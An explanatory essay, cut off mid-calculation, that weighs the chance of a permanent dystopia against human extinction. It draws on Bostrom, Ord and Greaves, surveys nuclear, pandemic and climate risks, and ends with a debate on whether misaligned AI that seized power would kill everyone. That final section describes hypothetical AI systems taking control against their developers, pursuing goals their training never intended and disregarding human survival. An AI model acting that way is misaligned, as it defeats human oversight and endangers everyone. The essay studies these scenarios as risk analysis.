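# Is a permanent dystopia more likely than human extinction, and how much should expert opinion count?

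## What is an unrecoverable dystopia, and how does it differ from extinction?

An existential catastrophe permanently destroys most of humanity's potential for a good future. Human extinction, perhaps caused by an engineered virus, is the obvious example, but an existential catastrophe can also leave billions of people alive. A single government might conquer the world, use new technology to make revolt hopeless, and keep its subjects in misery for the rest of human history. This outcome is usually called an unrecoverable dystopia, meaning a lasting civilisation whose future is bad or nearly worthless and which nobody can change for the better.

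The academic study of existential catastrophes is small and young, and it has mostly grouped extinction and dystopia together. This suits people who want to prevent both, but a single figure for "existential risk" doesn't show which is likelier. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out in *Democratising Risk*, their critique of the field, that the media have repeatedly misreported this as the chance of extinction.

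A dystopia is also harder to identify than extinction, which is a factual matter of whether any humans are alive. Whether a society is a dystopia depends partly on what makes a future good, and people disagree about that.

### Bostrom's classes and Ord's

The modern literature starts in 2002 with *Existential Risks*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and how severely. A global risk affects all of humankind. A terminal risk kills its victims or permanently cripples them. An existential risk is both global and terminal, so the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be horrible but "endurable" rather than terminal, since humanity could eventually recover.

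He then named four classes of existential disaster. In a "bang", a fairly sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life. In a "crunch", humans survive but never reach posthumanity, a stage at which technology has greatly extended human capacities. In a "shriek", they reach it but realise only a narrow range of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly and permanently loses the things we value.

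Dystopias appear in more than one category on this list. A world government that halts technological progress and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt is a crunch; Bostrom's example is Huxley's *Brave New World*. A repressive global regime with advanced technology is a shriek. Badly programmed superintelligence is listed as both a bang and a shriek. Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs and gave shrieks "substantial probability", but he did not compare shrieks with bangs. His remarks on likelihood, which he offered as a basis for discussion, therefore do not rank dystopia against extinction.

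Bostrom revised the scheme in 2013. As Cremer and Kemp summarise it, the new version lists four ways humanity could fail: going extinct before technological maturity, never reaching maturity (because civilisation collapses or stagnates), reaching it in an irredeemably flawed form, and reaching it but being ruined afterwards. Maturity means roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A tyranny could fall under stagnation if it held technology back, or under flawed maturity if it developed technology fully.

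A later scheme, from Ord (2020) in *The precipice*, is more useful for comparing dystopia with extinction. It classifies existential catastrophes by what gets locked in, where lock-in means that values, institutions or a distribution of power become fixed for an extremely long time. The result can be a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described collapse as survivors in a ruined environment, reduced to foraging forever, and dystopia as "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

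Ord also divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. *Dystopia*, an encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives examples of each. For a dystopia that nobody wants, it borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anybody who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system but obey it, because the others would kill whoever stopped first. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard example of a dystopia that a few people impose on the rest, and North Korea is arguably a real one confined to a single country.

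One strange kind of dystopia is the kind that most people want. Bostrom imagined a society that gradually hands over its life to digital minds until it is rich, intricate and busy, but contains nobody who feels anything. If well-being requires consciousness, this society is worthless, even if its inhabitants claim to be satisfied. Whether a society counts as a dystopia therefore depends partly on one's theory of value. People who care most about preventing suffering may not consider the unconscious society a catastrophe. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, might have to call even a future in which everyone always lived as well as the luckiest citizens of today's richest countries a dystopia, because most of the happiness that was possible would never exist.

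Cremer and Kemp object to stretching the term this far. They argue that, under Bostrom's definition, a humanity that lives sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technical progress has suffered an existential catastrophe, as has one wiped out by nuclear war. They doubt that many people would accept that. They propose studying the risk of extinction separately from the ethics of different societies, perhaps beginning with dystopias that most theories of value reject. This is a good objection to combining all these outcomes into a single number. It is much weaker against an estimate of something specific, such as the chance of a permanent world tyranny, which hardly anyone would consider a success.

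### How much must be lost, and for how long?

Defining existential catastrophe as the loss of "most of humanity's potential" requires a way to measure that potential. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the candidate definitions and shows what each would include. She begins with extinction alone. The extinction has to be premature, because everyone will die out eventually, if only at the heat death of the universe. It should not count as a disaster if our descendants evolve into a new species or move to other planets. The resulting definition is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", which leaves out permanent tyranny, unrecoverable collapse, and a ruined climate that can feed only a small population for the rest of time.

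To bring these in, Greaves uses extinction as a yardstick: an existential catastrophe is any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. Write E(now) for the expected value of the future as things stand, that is, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Let C be the event in question and X the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. C is then an existential catastrophe if

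E(now) − E(if C) > α × [E(now) − E(if X)]

where α is the "large fraction" of value that must go. Greaves suggests 90%, and adds that 50% would also be reasonable.

Whether a milder dystopia counts as a catastrophe depends on the threshold α, while the worst dystopias count either way. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected future is worth 100 and extinction 0. A regime that leaves a future worth 30 has destroyed 70% of the value, so it is a catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at 90%. A regime under which most lives are worse than nothing, with a total value of −20, has destroyed 120%, so it is a catastrophe at both thresholds.

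The baseline for measuring loss matters as much as the threshold. Greaves measures loss against the future we should expect, while Ord's "potential" can also mean the best future still possible. Suppose the best possible future is worth 10,000 and the expected one 100, because most paths are mediocre. A contented society that settles permanently for 100 loses nothing relative to the expected future, but it is a catastrophe when measured against the best possible one, because it forgoes 99% of that value.

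To test the definitions, Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but has around a 1% chance of being overthrown at some point. If potential meant the best future still possible, the takeover would have destroyed none of it, since a free and flourishing world could still come about. Greaves thinks this is plainly wrong and takes it as a reason to measure potential by expected value, which the takeover does destroy almost entirely. A dystopia can therefore count as unrecoverable even if escape is possible, as long as it is very unlikely.

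Another of Greaves's cases concerns when a catastrophe occurs. A dictatorship takes over the world with the help of powerful AI that makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows it is permanent. Everyone else rationally keeps hoping for liberation. Their expectations collapse when the truth comes out years later, but Greaves places the catastrophe at the takeover. She words her preferred definition so that an event counts because of what it causes, not what it reveals. A dystopia could therefore begin in 2060 without anyone outside the inner circle knowing it by 2100.

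She also considers defining catastrophe by what eventually happens. Under that definition, a tyranny that seemed permanent but fell after forty years would never have been an existential catastrophe, and nobody living under it could be sure how to classify it. Either approach is workable, but a forecaster has to pick one. Cremer and Kemp complain that the standard definitions don't specify how severe the loss must be or how likely it must be to be permanent. Greaves accepts the vagueness of α as a fair reflection of a vague concept. That is reasonable in philosophy, but it means that two forecasters with identical beliefs about the world can report different probabilities of dystopia.

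### Survival, control and value

Much of the confusion comes from running three questions together: whether humans survive, who controls the future, and how good that future is. The answers can come apart in almost any combination. Under a world tyranny humans survive and humans are in control, and the future is dreadful. Permanent human disempowerment, the lasting loss of human control over the future, is an answer to the question about control and settles neither of the others. Greaves even notes that if unfeeling AI took over and humanity died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided that the AI went on to create great numbers of beings with good lives. (It would still be human extinction in the sense used in what follows: the death of every human being, with no successors whom humans chose to become.)

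There are two sensible ways to count dystopias. The narrow count includes only oppressive orders run by humans. The wide count adds every other lasting bad future with survivors, including AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions. Five cases show where the two counts differ.

| Case | Do humans survive? | Who controls the future? | How good is it? | Narrow count | Wide count |
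|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World tyranny lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable | Yes, until then | Human rulers | Bad for nearly everyone | Dystopia | Dystopia |
| AI takeover with human survivors | Yes | AI systems | Bad or nearly worthless | Neither | Dystopia |
| Contented society that forgoes most of its potential | Yes | Its own members | Pleasant, far below what was possible | Neither | Dystopia on some views of value |
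| Chosen replacement by successors | Only through their successors | The successors | As good as the successors' lives | Neither | Neither, unless those lives are worthless |
| Pandemic that kills everyone | No | Nobody | No future left to value | Extinction | Extinction |

AI takeover with survivors moves most clearly, from "neither" to "dystopia". The contented society moves only for people who think a pleasant future can be nearly worthless because it falls so far short of what it might have been. Chosen replacement normally stays outside both counts, but if the successors feel nothing, it becomes Bostrom's busy and empty society and belongs in the wide count.

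The tyranny is better classified as a dystopia than as extinction, even though everyone eventually dies, and sooner than necessary if the regime never lets anyone leave the planet. The takeover destroys most of the future's value long before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and it makes more sense to classify each case by the event that did the damage. If the pandemic spares a few bands of foragers who can never rebuild, it causes unrecoverable collapse, which is neither extinction nor dystopia.

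### What it means to say that dystopia is likelier

With these distinctions, the claim can be stated precisely: an unrecoverable dystopia is more likely to begin by a given date, say 2100, than humans are to die out by then. The claim needs a date because extinction is certain over a long enough period. Which outcome is more likely may also differ between 2050 and 2200 if the means of killing everyone and the means of ruling everyone forever arrive at different times.

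A single number expresses the comparison. The dystopia share is the probability of dystopia divided by the summed probabilities of dystopia and extinction:

dystopia share = P(dystopia) / [P(dystopia) + P(extinction)]

If the share is above one half, dystopia is more likely than extinction. Suppose this century could take 1,000 equally probable courses (the figures are again invented). In 30 of them humanity dies out, in 20 a human tyranny becomes permanent, in 40 AI systems take over and leave survivors, and in 10 a contented society settles for very little. The narrow count treats only the tyrannies as dystopias, so the share is 20 out of 50, or 0.40, and extinction is more likely. The wide count includes all three kinds of survival, so the share is 70 out of 100, or 0.70, and dystopia is more likely, although the probabilities of the outcomes are the same. If the AI systems instead killed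 everyone in those 40 cases, which is disputed, the share would be 0.22 on the narrow count and 0.30 on the wide one.

Dystopia's share of the combined risk doesn't measure how large that risk is. The share is 0.70 whether dystopia and extinction have probabilities of 7% and 3% or 0.07% and 0.03%.

The horror of an outcome is not evidence that it will happen. Bostrom suspected that people have a "good-story bias" when judging which futures are realistic, because films and novels shape their judgment and sudden extinction makes a poor plot. Tyranny makes an excellent plot, so if he is right, people will tend to overestimate the likelihood of dystopia relative to extinction. He offered this bias as a conjecture and did not measure it.

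The likelihood of an outcome is also separate from how bad it would be. On the earlier scale, where the expected future is worth 100 and extinction 0, a tyranny full of suffering might be worth −200. That is a loss of 300, so even at half the probability of extinction it would account for a larger expected loss. A mild dystopia worth 20 would have to be 1.25 times as likely as extinction to account for the same expected loss. People also disagree about how bad these outcomes are. Greaves points out that some philosophers do not think premature extinction is enormously bad, for instance because they give far more weight to suffering than to happiness. Even they, she adds, are likely to regard a technologically entrenched tyranny as a catastrophe. Someone with this view can consistently believe that extinction is more probable and still spend a career on preventing dystopia.

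Bostrom wrote that a risk is also more serious if our actions can significantly raise or lower its probability. There is little reason to prioritize work on a risk whose probability nobody can change, however high it is.

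## How likely is extinction from causes other than AI?

A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would be by far the worst event in history, but it would leave about 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany. Pandemics, nuclear war and climate change could all kill enormous numbers of people, but it is much less clear that any of them could kill the last few thousand survivors, as extinction would require.

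### Why killing everyone is so hard

The deadliest plagues on record left most of the world's people alive. In a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord estimates that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, or 5–14% of the world's population. The diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas, together with war and conquest, may have killed 90% of the people there, or about a tenth of the world's population.

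In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review from the University of Cambridge, ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit. It would also have to leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children, and humanity would have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time.

Ord cites several estimates of the smallest population from which humanity could recover, and 7,000 is near the upper end. If 7,000 is enough, a disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999% of the people alive today to leave too few survivors. The survivors would also have to be able to find each other, so 7,000 people scattered across the world in tiny bands might not be enough, but one inhabited island could be.

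Some people are also very hard to reach. The blog post *Existential risk and future of humanity* (2020) reprints a passage in which Ord mentions uncontacted tribes, Antarctic researchers and the crews of nuclear submarines. A submarine crew helps prevent extinction only if the danger has passed by the time its food runs out and it has to come ashore, whereas an uncontacted tribe already feeds itself.

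Stored food lasts longer when fewer people are left to eat it. Suppose the world holds enough to feed everyone for four months. The same stock would feed 1% of the population for 33 years, if it didn't spoil and the survivors could get to it. Famine is therefore unlikely to kill all the survivors of a pandemic.

Whether the survivors could rebuild civilisation is a separate question. Ord points out in the interview that civilisation arose independently more than five times. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, replies that there has been only one industrial revolution. Ord has heard estimates of the chance of recovery ranging from about 10% to 99.9%. If the survivors never recovered, the result would be unrecoverable collapse, which counts as neither dystopia nor extinction.

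### What 200,000 years of survival tell us

For natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, there is a way to limit the risk without listing every hazard. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards cause extinction at a constant annual rate μ, the chance of surviving for t years is

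P(survival for t years) = e^(−μt)

If the extinction rate were 1 in 20,000 a year, μt would be 10, and the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Our ancestors could have been that lucky, but a lower rate explains their survival much better.

To bound the annual extinction rate μ from above, we choose the lowest probability of surviving 200,000 years that we will accept, then solve for μ. If we choose one in ten, then e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1, so the bound is about 1 in 87,000 a year, or 1 in 870 per century. If we choose one in a million, it is about 1 in 14,000 a year, or 1 in 145 per century. The probability that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000 also depends on what one believed beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 90%. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, tightens the one-in-ten bound to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700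 per century.

A long record of survival may be what any observer would find, because nobody could make this calculation if humans had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this biases the bounds on the extinction rate by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own past. If that capability arises by chance in a single step, accounting for the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. The effect is small because, if extinction rates were high, the few species that reached science would mostly have done so early and would see only a short record of survival.

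The argument fails if science can never arise in less than about 200,000 years, because our survival so far would then be no evidence about the risk of extinction. The paper rejects this as implausible, partly because signs of modern behaviour appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and Western Asia. The bounds also fit the fossil record of other species, such as *Homo erectus*, which lasted over 1.7 million years.

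The result covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that an old hazard might do more damage to a fragile modern civilisation than it did to early humans. But for a natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction, modern conditions would have to have raised the danger at least fourteenfold.

Humanity's long survival is weak evidence that new technologies are safe, because our ancestors never faced them. We have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and the same formula applied to that period rules out only extinction rates above 2.8% a year. A rate of 2.8% would mean a 94% chance of extinction within a century. For a pathogen that nobody has made yet, we have no track record at all. The new risks may still be low, but we have to estimate them by asking how each one could kill everyone.

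### Nuclear war

The main way nuclear war could cause extinction is through nuclear winter, since blast and radiation would not reach everyone. Smoke from burning cities, industrial sites and oilfields would rise into the upper atmosphere, dim the sun for years and ruin harvests. Scientists disagree about how severe this would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a model by Xia and colleagues in which a war between the United States and Russia could kill over five billion people, and another by Reisner and colleagues with much less soot and milder effects.

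Even if a nuclear winter killed five billion people, more than three billion would still be alive. The strongest obstacle to extinction is that some of them live in places like New Zealand, which isn't much of a target, has plenty of fish, and is surrounded by sea that moderates its climate. Ord says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the scientists now working on nuclear winter don't suggest that it could cause extinction, and that those who are asked don't see how it would.

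One of these scientists, Luke Oman, estimated the chance that nobody would survive a particularly severe nuclear winter, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 (recorded in Aird 2020, a database of published risk estimates).

Ord's own estimate has two parts. He gives a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war within a century and a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential:

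0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

The 2% includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. If we replace it with the higher of Oman's figures, and generously assume that every full-scale war produces that much soot, the chance of extinction falls to 1 in 200,000.

This gap exists mostly because Oman was judging one known route to extinction, whereas Ord worries mainly about routes that nobody has thought of. That worry is reasonable, because nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter. Ord also notes that a future arms race could produce arsenals many times larger than those of the Cold War, which would make global fallout a threat again. Both points are reasons to estimate a risk above 1 in 200,000, but neither supports 2% in particular.

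### Engineered pandemics and mirror life

Natural pandemics are unlikely to cause human extinction. A disease would have to infect nearly everyone and then kill or sterilise nearly all of them, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how this could happen. Natural selection doesn't favour such a disease, because killing the host helps a pathogen only if it helps the pathogen spread.

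People could design a pathogen to kill. Ord considers accidents in research that makes pathogens more dangerous, biological weapons built by states, and attacks by groups that want to kill everyone. States have the most resources, but they want their own citizens to survive. Ord expects more of the risk over the century to come from small groups, because techniques that once required a leading scientist soon become available to students, and the more people who can use them, the more likely it is that one of them wants to end the world.

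People who want to kill everyone are rare. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve agent attacks and tried to weaponise anthrax. But even Aum hoped to spare its several thousand members, who could have been enough to continue the species.

The biggest obstacle to extinction by a virus is that it would have to reach every isolated group before any country managed to close its borders or develop a treatment. Success in one place would be enough to prevent extinction.

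Mirror life might get around part of this obstacle. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and all known life uses the same form of each of the main ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that in 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating one. They argued that mirror bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. If they also spread through the environment and killed crops, a remote community could starve without any contact with an infected person.

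The strongest obstacle to extinction from a mirror bacterium is that nobody had made one at the time of the warning, and the scientists best placed to pursue the work were asking for it to stop. Much less is known about what would stop the bacterium from spreading if someone made one, and ÓhÉigeartaigh gives no probability that it would kill everyone.

Estimates for engineered pandemics as a whole vary widely. Ord gives a 1 in 30 chance that they cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Aird also lists an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of about 0.00019% a year for biological warfare and terrorism, or about 1 in 5,000 over a century.

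### Climate change

Extreme warming could make large areas too hot for people to work outdoors, and several feedbacks might amplify it. Frozen soils and icy deposits of methane under the sea each hold more carbon than humans have ever emitted. In one climate model that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, low clouds break up at very high levels of carbon dioxide, which adds another 8°C, although the scientists behind the model stress the uncertainties. The most extreme possibility is a "moist greenhouse" effect, which would add perhaps 40°C. Ord doubts this can happen but could not find evidence strong enough to rule it out.

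Short of that, the strongest reason to doubt that warming would cause extinction is that some regions would probably stay livable. Ord looked at models with up to about 20°C of warming, and substantial parts of the Earth, such as coasts and high plateaus, still seemed habitable. Most people might die in such a world, but he couldn't find a way for it to kill everyone. He still gives climate change a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, mainly because the change is unprecedented and the models could be missing something.

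Kemp and colleagues, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, call the worst climate outcomes "dangerously unexplored" and argue that warming could make other threats worse. Nuclear war could do the same, since a country short of food would struggle to contain a new disease. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers extinction from a combination of disasters more plausible than extinction from a single one, particularly where pandemics are involved, but he thinks that total extinction "remains a very high bar" even for several threats together.

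### Ord's figures and the sceptics

Ord's 2020 estimates, which Aird collects, are the most widely quoted in the field. They cover existential catastrophe, not just extinction, so the chance of extinction in each row of the table is no higher than the figure shown.

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 | Ord's view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 | No revision |
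| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Higher |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Lower |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | No revision |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | No revision |
| Other risks from human activity, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | No revision |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Total | 1 in 6 | No new figure |

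The right-hand column comes from a talk Ord gave in early 2024. He lowered climate risk because emissions were on course to stay well below the worst scenarios and because climate scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which was now 2.5–4°C instead of 1.5–4.5°C. He raised nuclear risk because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, and a collapse in funding for arms control work. On pandemics, COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions but also shown that scientists could produce vaccines within a year. He gave no new numbers, saying he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had moved that far.

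James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, arrives at a far lower figure for engineered pandemics. Aird lists it as a 0.0002% chance of extinction over the century, which is more than ten thousand times smaller than Ord's 1 in 30. Fodor multiplies five probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

- A pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible: 1%.
- Making it becomes feasible within a century: 10%.
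- Somebody makes and releases it: 20%.
- Public health measures fail in every major country: 10%.
- Medicine fails to produce a remedy in time: 10%.

The product is two in a million. Fodor argues that very deadly pathogens tend to spread less well, that nobody could properly test one as a weapon without attracting attention, and that cheaper biotechnology helps the many people working on cures as well as the few who want to cause harm.

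Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Fodor estimates extinction and Ord estimates existential catastrophe. This could explain a factor of ten thousand only if Ord thinks nearly all catastrophic pandemics would leave survivors who never recover. A more serious reply is that Fodor bases his 1% on natural pathogens, which evolution never selected for killing all their hosts. His last two steps are also questionable, since a pathogen that could cause extinction would probably be hard to contain and treat.

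The result is very sensitive to these choices. Raising the chance that such a pathogen is possible to 10% and the chance of each response failing to 50% makes the product 1 in 2,000, or 250 times higher. Fodor says that nobody should take his numbers very seriously and offers them mainly to show how far he disagrees with Ord.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general complaint in his series *Exaggerating the risks*. He writes that people who work on existential risk often stress how many people could live in the future, but seldom how small a probability can be. The chance of a given event causing extinction might be 1 in 10,000, but it might also be 1 in 10 billion or far less. An estimate like 1 in 10,000 is therefore a substantial claim that needs evidence, and Thorstad argues that Ord doesn't provide enough for his estimates of the risk from either natural or engineered pandemics.

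One of the two main replies from Ord's defenders concerns secrecy. Ord says he held back quite a lot when writing about biological threats, because a published list of ways around the obstacles might help somebody overcome them. This is a sensible policy, but it leaves outsiders with little to assess, and Ord himself says they shouldn't simply trust people who claim to have heard frightening things.

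The other reply is that people who give very low estimates are too confident in the models behind them. Suppose someone is 99% sure of a model on which the risk is 1 in a billion, but gives 1% to a model on which it is 1 in 1,000. Their overall estimate should be about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the model they think is probably wrong. But Thorstad's point still applies to the second model, which should get 1% only if there is some reason to believe it. If any alarming model got 1% automatically, we would have to worry about every disaster anyone could imagine.

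Thorstad is right about the burden of proof. The published arguments don't support a probability of extinction by engineered pandemic as high as 1 in 30, or one as low as two in a million, which would require confidence about what will be biologically possible over the next hundred years.

### What this leaves on the extinction side

Apart from AI, most of the remaining extinction risk comes from engineered biology and technologies not yet invented. The history of *Homo* bounds natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Specialists know of no likely way for nuclear war to cause extinction, and there is hardly any way climate change could. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks undeveloped technologies are plausibly the greatest direct risk of extinction. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks supports this view, but not all of it can be counted as extinction risk, because a new technology could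 just as well produce a permanent tyranny.

The published evidence gives little reason to put the chance of extinction from causes other than AI above 1% this century, although it can't exclude a higher figure. If that chance is 0.1% and AI is left out of the comparison altogether, a permanent dystopia is more likely than extinction when its probability exceeds 0.1%. With Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, its probability would have to exceed about 3%.

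AI's share of extinction risk depends on how large the risk from other causes is. If unaligned AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, as Ord estimates, and everyone dies in only one in ten of those cases, AI contributes a 1% chance of extinction. That is ten times the risk from all other causes if they contribute 0.1%, but less than a third of it if engineered pandemics alone contribute 1 in 30. The 0.1% figure is better supported, and if it is right, the chance of extinction depends mostly on whether an AI takeover would leave any survivors.

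## If misaligned AI took control, would humanity die out?

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Whether such systems are likely to take over is a separate question from what would happen to people afterwards. The wide count of dystopias includes takeovers that leave survivors in a bad future, so what happens to people after a takeover could determine whether dystopia or extinction is more likely.

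Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an argument for extinction has to explain how a disaster could start, why nobody could stop it, and why no scattered group of people would adapt and survive. Isolated groups might escape a virus, but an AI could search for them if it had a reason to, so most of the dispute is about what its reasons would be.

### The case for extinction

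The best-known case for extinction is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out the argument. Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it produces the outputs they want, which doesn't let them choose its goals. Similarly, evolution favoured ancestors who liked the taste of energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener that contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to end up about as far from what its developers wanted. They also expect it to pursue those goals persistently and to defeat anyone who resists, since it could copy itself, think faster than people and work without rest.

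The AI wouldn't need to hate anyone. Most people wish orangutans well, but we still destroy their forests because we want the land.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives several reasons why a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would kill people. We need air, water, food and sunlight to live, and it could use the same matter and energy for almost any other goal. We might also threaten it by building a rival superintelligence with different goals. Even if the first AI did not treat us as a threat, it might build self-replicating machinery so quickly that the waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

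In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) responds to the suggestion that an AI would mine asteroids and leave us alone. He argues that it could take energy from space and also from Earth's plants and animals. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze even if the AI had no use for anything here. Soares adds that killing people would be easier than watching them forever to make sure they never built a competitor.

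One argument that humanity would survive relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker partner. MIRI answers that the argument fails when the stronger party gains more by taking what the weaker one has. After cars replaced horses, people didn't find new work for most horses, and the number of horses fell sharply.

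MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Since they expect AI to be the cause, they must believe that a takeover would kill everyone at least about 90% of the time. Even if a takeover were certain, the chance of extinction would be only 50% if half of takeovers killed everyone.

Soares's essay argues only that an AI *completely indifferent* to people would kill them. He says the case for likely extinction also needs the claim that AI won't care about us at all. In the discussion below the essay, he says he can't rule out with high confidence that humanity would get some small future, perhaps in an alien zoo or on an asteroid converted into a computer.

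### The cost of keeping people alive

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote a detailed reply in 2025, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He agrees that if AIs had all the power and no reason to spare people, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he thinks a very weak reason might be enough to prevent this, because sparing people would take so few resources.

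Keeping people alive would set the AIs back mainly by delaying their expansion into space. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach, so an AI that starts spreading later can reach slightly fewer of them. Greenblatt guesses that the delay would be less than a month, and thinks it would very likely be less than a year. The AIs would then lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. If they kept people only as uploads, which are digital copies of their minds, they might lose about a trillionth. Neither option requires the AIs to preserve the Earth, since they could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

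Yudkowsky answers a version of this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's light. He compares asking a superintelligence to let that light past its solar collectors to asking Bernard Arnault for $77, the same share of his $170 billion, and says Arnault would refuse.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, draws the opposite lesson from human generosity in his reply to Soares. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more on protecting nature, for example, or on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Arnault may refuse to give a stranger $77, but he would presumably pay it to avoid killing everyone on Earth. We can't tell from this comparison whether an AI would feel the same way, and the small amount matters only if the AI is willing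 to give up something to spare us.

Greenblatt suggests two sources for such a motive. Training might leave an AI with some concern for people, or someone else, such as aliens it meets or expects to meet, might offer it something in return for sparing people. He also includes stranger trades in which the parties never communicate. For instance, an AI might reason that it could be in a simulation whose builders reward AIs for sparing their makers.

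The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, suggests several more motives AIs might have for keeping humans alive. They might have promised to protect people in exchange for help, feel something like nostalgia, or want human subjects for experiments. He estimates that current civilisation needs only one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources. If there are many AIs, he argues, humanity would survive even if only a tiny fraction of them cared a tiny amount about it.

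Greenblatt gives three reasons why a small motive might not save us:

- **Impatience.** An AI that cares mostly about the near future might find even a month's delay too expensive. He notes that an impatient AI would also have less to gain from taking over and would be more willing to make a deal with humans.
- **Competition.** If several AIs are racing to expand and can't agree to slow down, any that stops to protect people could lose a large share of the resources.
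- **Neglect.** Human organisations almost never get round to very cheap things that they care about only slightly, and AIs might not either.

Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Expanding a few days sooner gains AIs as a whole almost nothing, but it could win one of them a much larger share of the resources. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a related danger, in which competition leads AIs to devote whatever share of their activity to human interests makes them grow fastest. If that share is less than people need, AIs do them more harm than good, and the harm increases as the number of AIs grows. AIs can therefore keep some concern for humans under competition, but too little to sustain them. The model doesn't show how likely this is.

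Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, such fights are less likely to kill us, but our survival depends on the motives of one AI.

### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs in control would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. The chance that it exists and works is then

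0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He rounds this to 70%. He also allows a 30% chance that the motive is much stronger, so that AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources for it. He therefore lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%, which changes the result to 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72.

This leaves a 28% chance that nothing protects people from industrial expansion. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, so Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people and a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't explain how he gets from 25% to 15%, but 15% matches the chance that AIs have no motive to spare us, in which case he thinks nobody would survive.

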